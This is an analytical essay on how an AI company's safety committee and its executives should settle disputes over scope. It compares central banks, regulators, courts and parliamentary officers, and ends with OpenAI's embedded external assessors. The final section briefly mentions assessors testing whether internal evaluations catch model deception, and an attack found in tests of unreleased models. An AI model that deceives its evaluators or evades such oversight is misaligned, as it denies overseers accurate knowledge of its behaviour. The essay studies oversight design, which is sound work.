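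OpenAI's structure is stronger in one respect. The nonprofit is a party to the contract covering its safety committee's approval right, so it should be able to sue in its own name. But the directors who sit on both boards would be voting on whether to sue a company they help run.

A right to sue is also of little use to a body if its opponents can replace its members. At the end of August 2026, Ben & Jerry's added three independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights, free speech, and environmental and economic justice, according to Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. The old directors allege that Magnum had said it would appoint the independent directors itself from then on. People chosen by the owner have less reason to provoke it, though the new directors may still defend the mission forcefully. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in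 *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the issue was whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

An AI company could protect its safety committee by putting the rules on eligibility, terms and quorum in a charter that nobody can amend without the committee's consent. New limits should apply only to members who join later. The company would still need a way to remove a member who bullies staff or leaks secrets, and the other members may be too loyal to their colleague to use it. The charter could let the company suspend a member for a stated reason while an outside investigator examines the evidence. The remaining members could choose a temporary replacement, so that the company doesn't gain a vote on the committee.

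## Who settles the matter when two mandates collide?

The merger agreement at Ben & Jerry's made a board responsible for the mission and an owner responsible for the business, but named nobody to decide which of them controlled a decision that involved both. An organisation can avoid that gap by making a single body responsible for both aims. If it keeps two bodies, it needs an arbiter to decide which one controls such a decision.

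### One body with two aims

In 1977, Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. One committee with twelve votes sets interest rates with both aims in mind, so nobody has to sort its decisions into employment decisions and price decisions. The aims can still conflict, as they did in December 2025, when inflation was above the Fed's 2% target and the job market was weakening. Nine members voted to cut rates by a quarter of a percentage point, one wanted a cut twice as large, and two wanted no cut. Nobody disputed that the decision was the committee's, and the majority settled it that day.

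A single body with two mandates can neglect one of them without anybody noticing. A 1994 law let the Fed ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed didn't issue broad rules until July 2008, after the housing crash had begun. The Fed's board could attend to other things without having to overrule the staff who cared about borrowers. In 2010, Congress moved the job to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Protecting borrowers could now conflict openly with protecting banks, so Congress made a council of financial regulators the arbiter. The council could strike down one of the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote if the rule endangered the banking system.

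Anthropic's board, which decides safety and business questions together, could also neglect safety without it being noticed. A company with separate safety and business bodies is more likely to discover such neglect, because the safety body's job is to object to it, but the company must then deal with those objections.

### Three regulators that lost their second job

American governments have several times taken promotion away from an agency that was also responsible for safety. The Atomic Energy Commission encouraged civilian nuclear power and regulated it. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission, gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave its research to another agency. Much of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still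 influenced the NRC's regulation. In 2024, Congress partly reversed the separation by telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. Congress was asking a safety regulator to consider the benefits of what it regulates.

Until 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. In May of that year, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of being too lenient with a fast-growing airline. In October, Congress removed the promotional wording and made safety the highest priority. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they didn't expect the FAA's organisation or functions to change. They wanted to address a public perception that the two duties conflicted.

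The new wording did not change who first decided whether something was a safety matter. The FAA continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting new flight-control software on the 737 MAX as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

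The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated the safety of their rigs. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill. The Interior Department then divided the agency into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau. The two bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, who was therefore responsible for selling leases and making drilling safe. A presidential commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, whose director would serve a fixed term, but Congress didn't create one.

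The effect of these changes on safety is hard to measure. Deaths on American airlines fell steeply in the two decades after 1996, but aircraft were also improving and airlines were sharing more data about near misses. One clear gain is that officials with only a safety mandate cannot defend a weak rule by pointing to the industry's need to grow.

Putting leasing and safety in separate bureaus also moved their disagreements up to the assistant secretary to settle. The assistant secretary's own superiors wanted more oil in some years and more caution in others. A company that separates its safety team from its product team and has both report to the chief executive likewise leaves the chief executive to settle their disagreements.

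### The European Central Bank's mediation panel

The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Since November 2014, it has also been responsible for supervising their banks. The two jobs can conflict. If many banks are weak, a supervisor might want low interest rates to keep them from failing. Officials who set rates might want supervisors to be lenient so that banks lend more.

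The ECB's Supervisory Board, made up mostly of national bank supervisors, drafts supervisory decisions, and its Governing Council, which sets interest rates, can object to them. According to the founding regulation, reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, a draft is adopted unless the Council objects within ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Council must give its reasons for objecting in writing, "in particular stating monetary policy concerns". The words "in particular" leave room for other concerns, so the Council doesn't have to prove that its objection is about monetary policy.

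If the Governing Council objects to a Supervisory Board draft, national supervisors who disagree can ask for mediation. Under the regulation, a mediation panel "shall resolve" the difference, but the European Central Bank (2014) made the panel's opinion non-binding on both bodies when it wrote the panel's rules. This is probably because the EU treaties make the Governing Council one of the ECB's decision-making bodies, and an ordinary regulation can't change that. The Supervisory Board may respond to the opinion with a new draft, but the Council can object again, so the Council keeps the final say.

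The panel has one member from each participating country, who must come from the Council or the Supervisory Board. A group of five prepares each case, and it can't include a member from a country whose supervisor has complained. A national supervisor has to ask for mediation within five working days, and the Supervisory Board can't start it by itself. The panel can consider each objection only once, and its proceedings are confidential.

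Mediation is also slow. The Supervisory Board has ten working days from the objection to file a request, the panel has 20 to give its opinion, and the Board has ten more to produce a new draft. The Council then gets another ten. That is up to 50 working days, or ten weeks, and a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank would be over long before then. The chairs can shorten some of the stages in urgent cases.

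Nobody knows how well the panel would work. In a 2017 review, the European Commission reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) had never used it, because the Council had never objected to a draft. The panel's rules were still in the August 2026 edition of the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume III*.

The Council might have raised no objections because it agreed with the Supervisory Board, because the Board avoided drafts the Council would dislike, or because both bodies were overloaded. The ECB took about 1,500 supervisory decisions in 2015 and 1,835 in 2016, about seven every working day. The European Commission found that this volume kept both bodies from concentrating on important matters. In 2017, the ECB began letting managers take some routine decisions, such as approving many of the people appointed to run banks.

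The two sides also shared lawyers. The Commission found that supervisory lawyers usually handled supervisory questions, but other parts of the legal service had sometimes interpreted the founding regulation when a question also concerned the ECB as an institution. Those lawyers answered to a member of the Executive Board, which runs the whole bank. The Commission had no evidence of an actual conflict of interest, but it wanted to look more closely. Nika (2020) concludes that the ECB has not fully separated its two jobs. At a company, the chief lawyer often interprets the safety committee's charter, and a committee that wants a different interpretation will need its own lawyer.

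### Two courts and one bond-buying programme

The ECB had a much more serious dispute over its other boundary, between monetary policy and economic policy. The EU treaties give monetary policy in the euro area to the ECB but leave economic policy mainly to national governments. During the debt crisis of 2012, the ECB announced it was ready to buy the bonds of troubled governments, without a fixed limit, if they accepted certain conditions. The German politician Peter Gauweiler and others complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that rescuing governments was economic policy and that the ECB had no power to do it.

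In 2014, the German court asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling for the first time, and made clear that it thought the complaint was probably right. The EU court upheld the programme in June 2015. It classified the programme as monetary policy, mainly because the ECB wanted its interest-rate decisions to work throughout the euro area and because buying bonds is a normal tool of central banks. Side effects on economic policy did not change the classification. The German court accepted the ruling with conditions in 2016, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the programme.

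A different programme had begun in March 2015, and by the end of 2018 the ECB and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation. Heinrich Weiss, a businessman, and others challenged it in Germany. The EU court upheld this programme too, in December 2018. On 5 May 2020, the German court refused by seven votes to one to follow that ruling, holding that the EU court had examined the programme so poorly that it had exceeded its own authority. It also found that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the programme's monetary aim against its effects on savers, house prices and failing companies. The judges gave the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, three months to stop taking part unless the ECB showed that it had done this.

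Both courts had a good argument. If every national court could decide where the ECB's powers end, the bank might face different limits in each country. But Germany had given the EU only limited powers. If the ECB could bring a measure within those powers by stating a monetary aim, and the EU court accepted that aim without examining the effects closely, the limits would barely restrict the bank. The same worry applies to a safety committee that can claim authority over any decision by saying that it acts for safety.

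Competence-competence, a court's power to rule on its own jurisdiction, could not settle this, because each court claimed the last word and neither accepted the other as its superior. People outside the courts resolved the immediate problem. In June 2020, the ECB's Governing Council discussed whether its bond purchases were proportionate. The ECB had never accepted that it answered to the German court, but it let the Bundesbank pass documents on to the German government and parliament. In July, the parliament declared itself satisfied. Purchases continued throughout, and in 2021 the German court rejected a request to enforce its ruling.

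The European Commission began legal action against Germany over the ruling in June 2021 and dropped it in December. Germany had affirmed the EU court's authority and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat, although a government can't tell independent judges how to rule. Which court has the last word remains unsettled.

The ECB could keep buying bonds while the judges argued, so delay favoured the bank. If a safety committee and an executive team appealed to different authorities, delay would also favour the executives unless someone had stopped the release. Still, the ruling got the ECB to explain a choice it should have explained more fully. An arbiter that can demand reasons may be useful even if it can't enforce its decisions.

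### Officers who decide what a bill is about

Parliaments often need to settle such disputes within days. In Britain, the unelected House of Lords can delay most bills from the House of Commons for about a year, but a "money bill" for only a month. The distinction dates from the Parliament Act 1911, which followed the Lords' rejection of the government's 1909 budget. The Speaker, who presides over the Commons, decides whether a bill qualifies. The Speaker must consult two senior members, if practicable, before signing a certificate, which no court may question.

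The Speaker's power to certify money bills is easier to accept because the Speaker gives up party politics on taking office and because the test is narrow. A money bill must contain only provisions about matters such as taxes, public spending and government loans, so a single clause on another subject disqualifies it. Speakers have often refused to certify the government's annual Finance Bill for that reason. The rule also discourages ministers from hiding an unrelated measure in a tax bill, since the whole bill would lose its protection from the Lords. A company could borrow this idea by letting executives classify a decision as purely commercial only if no part of it changes what a model can do, who can use it or how staff monitor it.

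The US Senate has a weaker officer, the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who advises on what can go in a special kind of budget bill. These bills need only a majority, while most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. A provision doesn't belong in such a bill if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. In February 2021, the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that Democrats could not use a budget bill to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour, and they dropped the provision. Congress's budget office had estimated that the rise would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, so an effect could be large and still count as incidental.

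They could have ignored her, because the parliamentarian only advises and the senator or vice-president in the chair makes the ruling. The majority's leaders can also replace the parliamentarian, as Republicans did in 2001 after Robert Dove's advice on budget bills frustrated them. That threat may influence the advice even when nobody mentions it.

Senators can also change the measurements the advice depends on. In 2025, Republicans wanted to make expiring tax cuts permanent. This would cost nearly $4 trillion over ten years compared with existing law, under which the cuts would end, but almost nothing compared with existing tax rates. The Republican chair of the Budget Committee claimed the right to choose the second comparison, and the Senate backed him by 53 votes to 47. An officer who rules on scope has little power if one side chooses the numbers, as the banks did to their advantage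 when they changed their risk models.

### Six possible holders of the final say

A company could give the final say on scope to the safety committee, the main board, a panel drawn from both, a neutral officer, a court or a regulator. The ratings below are judgements and depend heavily on how the drafters set up each arrangement.

| Holder | Speed | Information | Independence | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
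| Mission-bound body | Days | Good only if staff tell it enough | Free of the owners' interests, but inclined to claim too much | Strong if staff cannot proceed without its approval |
| Profit-bound body | Hours or days | Usually the best | Poor, because it gains from the "business" label | Strong, since it directs the staff |
| Joint panel | Weeks, with a risk of deadlock | Good, because both sides contribute | Mixed, because its members come from the two sides | Weak if it only gives opinions |
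| Neutral officer | Hours or days | Limited to what the officer can demand or the two sides supply | Good if neither side can dismiss the officer | Strong only if the ruling is final |
| Court | Often months or years, though it can order a freeze sooner | Thorough but late | Very good | Very strong, if somebody has the right to sue |
| Regulator | Weeks to years | Uneven, though it can demand records | Good towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Strong if it can issue orders or fines |

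The main board is a weaker choice than it appears in the table, because it is a party to the dispute. It is fast, well informed and able to enforce its rulings, but if it can declare any decision commercial, it can take back everything the charter gave to the safety committee.

The ECB's joint panel is slow, can only advise, and is made up of people from the two bodies in dispute. A company's panel could do better with an odd number of members, a neutral chair and binding rulings. But the chair would then cast the deciding vote whenever the two sides disagreed, so the company might as well appoint the chair as its neutral officer.

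Courts are best at making people obey a decision, but the 2026 ruling on Ben & Jerry's shows how much a case depends on who has the right to sue. Under OpenAI's memorandum, too, a safety researcher has no obvious way to bring a case. A newer model might also replace a release within a few months, so a court that took a year would be ruling on a product customers no longer used.

A regulator can punish a company for misclassifying decisions and can compare its conduct with its competitors'. But it would struggle to rule on every internal dispute, because it would need staff who understood unreleased models. It is also exposed to political pressure, as the history of the NRC and the safety bureau for oil rigs suggests.

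For most companies, a neutral officer backed by a court would probably work best. The officer could be a retired judge or a safety specialist whom both bodies choose in advance for a fixed term and neither can dismiss alone. A lawyer may struggle to judge whether a test environment is sealed, and an engineer to interpret an ambiguous charter, so either will need an adviser from the other profession.

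### Should the safety body decide its own scope?

There is a strong argument for letting the safety committee decide instead of the officer. If anybody else has the final say, that person can shrink the committee's powers one dispute at a time without amending the charter. Also, when the committee claims a decision needlessly, the result is usually only a delay, but a safety decision that executives wrongly keep may do permanent harm.

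A made-up example shows how this can favour the committee. Suppose the two sides dispute 100 decisions a year, ten of which affect safety. As in the earlier model of referrals, a full review by the committee causes a loss of 2 through delay and prevents an average loss of 50 if the decision affects safety. The committee would claim all 100 decisions. Executives would send it only 20, including five of the ten that affect safety. An outside reviewer would send it 25, including nine of the ten, but the company would have to hold all 100 while the reviewer looked at them, losing 0.4 on each.

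| Who decides | Loss prevented | Cost of full reviews | Cost of holds | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | 500 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Executives | 250 | 40 | 0 | 210 |
| Outside reviewer | 450 | 50 | 40 | 360 |

In this example, the committee does better than the executives even though 90% of its claims are wrong. The outside reviewer does best, but only because the review is quick. If each hold costs *h*, the reviewer's net benefit is

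$$450 - 50 - 100h = 400 - 100h$$

This equals the committee's 300 when *h* is 1, or half the cost of a full review. If outside review takes more than that, the company would do better to let the committee define its own scope. With different error rates, the executives could do better. If they identified eight of the ten dangerous decisions, they would prevent a loss of 400 at a cost of 40, for a net benefit of 360.

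The main objection is that a committee with this power could veto almost anything the company does, because almost every decision at an AI company has some connection with safety. It wouldn't need to use the veto often, because it could threaten to claim authority over a pricing decision unless executives gave way on something else. Members who believed the company was moving too fast might see nothing wrong with this, because slowing everything down would serve their mission.

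A committee bound to the mission has its own reasons for restraint, since a company that can't sell anything can't pay for safety research. But owners who rely on that restraint have to trust the members' judgement on the very question in dispute. Executives could equally argue that everyone should trust them because a disaster would be bad for business.

A better reply is to let the committee claim a decision provisionally by stating in writing how it could affect safety. The company would then have to wait while the outside reviewer took up to, say, five working days to decide whether a reasonable person could hold that view. The reviewer could do this quickly because it is easier than deciding whether the committee is right. If the view was reasonable, the committee would keep the decision; otherwise, the executives could go ahead at once.

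If the reviewer misses the deadline, the hold should continue until a substitute reviewer rules, and the company should appoint the substitute in advance. Executives will want the hold to lapse instead, but they could then win by sending thousands of documents on the fourth day. The charter could also allow the committee a limited number of failed claims, perhaps five a year, after which it would need a unanimous vote to make another. The committee would have to save its claims for decisions it cared about, though it might run out in a year when executives behaved unusually badly.

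Banks can challenge the ECB's supervisory decisions before an Administrative Board of Review, whose five members come from outside the ECB and the national supervisors. The reviewers give an opinion within two months, and the Supervisory Board must then draft a new decision, which may repeat the original. The original decision stays in force during the review unless the reviewers propose suspending it and the Governing Council agrees.

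By December 2016, the reviewers had completed 19 cases, according to the European Commission. Banks withdrew four after reaching agreements with the ECB. In six, the ECB reached the same decision as before, and in seven it amended its decision, usually by adding reasons. The reviewers declined to review the other two because they concerned letters from the Supervisory Board's chair or from senior managers, which did not count as decisions. The form of a document can therefore put it outside a review board's scope. A company's rule should cover any action that affects safety, whether or not executives have recorded it as a decision.

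Those results suggest that outside reviewers seldom stop an institution from functioning, and may improve its explanations more than its decisions. But these reviewers handled complaints from banks, which know when the ECB has ruled against them, while a safety committee may not know that it has anything to complain about.

### How OpenAI settles disputes with its embedded assessors

Outsiders working inside a company could find some of the problems that staff never refer to the committee. The four organisations that OpenAI named in November 2026 might do this for parts of its safety work. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Over six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will study whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour in models. They take no payment from OpenAI,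 but OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it may go to the committee directly if that fails. The committee also gets the unredacted findings, which gives its members a source of information besides the company's managers.

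Under Transluce's terms, it can ask for more access and "OpenAI decides whether we get it", but the terms don't specify whether the committee can overrule a refusal. The committee could try to use its powers under the memorandum, but it would have to argue that access for assessors is a safety practice within its remit. Because the two boards overlap, Transluce may also be appealing partly to directors of the company it is complaining about.

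Transluce can also make a dispute public, because it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack came from tests of unreleased models. The committee may be the only independent reader of findings about problems with those models.

Redactions raise another dispute over labels, because a company can call an embarrassing fact confidential. Another of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish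 what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Apollo statement that contains these terms. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

The rules on conversations may be a greater obstacle. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks managers have mislabelled a dangerous test would probably not want those managers to know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that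 none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show staff debating whether a problem was serious enough to report.

OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. A company needs some control over who discusses its secrets with outsiders. But Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the promise.

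The assessments cover models, training and monitoring, so an assessor would have no particular reason to see a military contract or the dismissal of a safety researcher. OpenAI could make this route more useful by letting any employee speak privately to an assessor about whether a decision should have gone to the committee. To protect OpenAI's secrets, the assessor would pass the concern to the committee and publish nothing about it.
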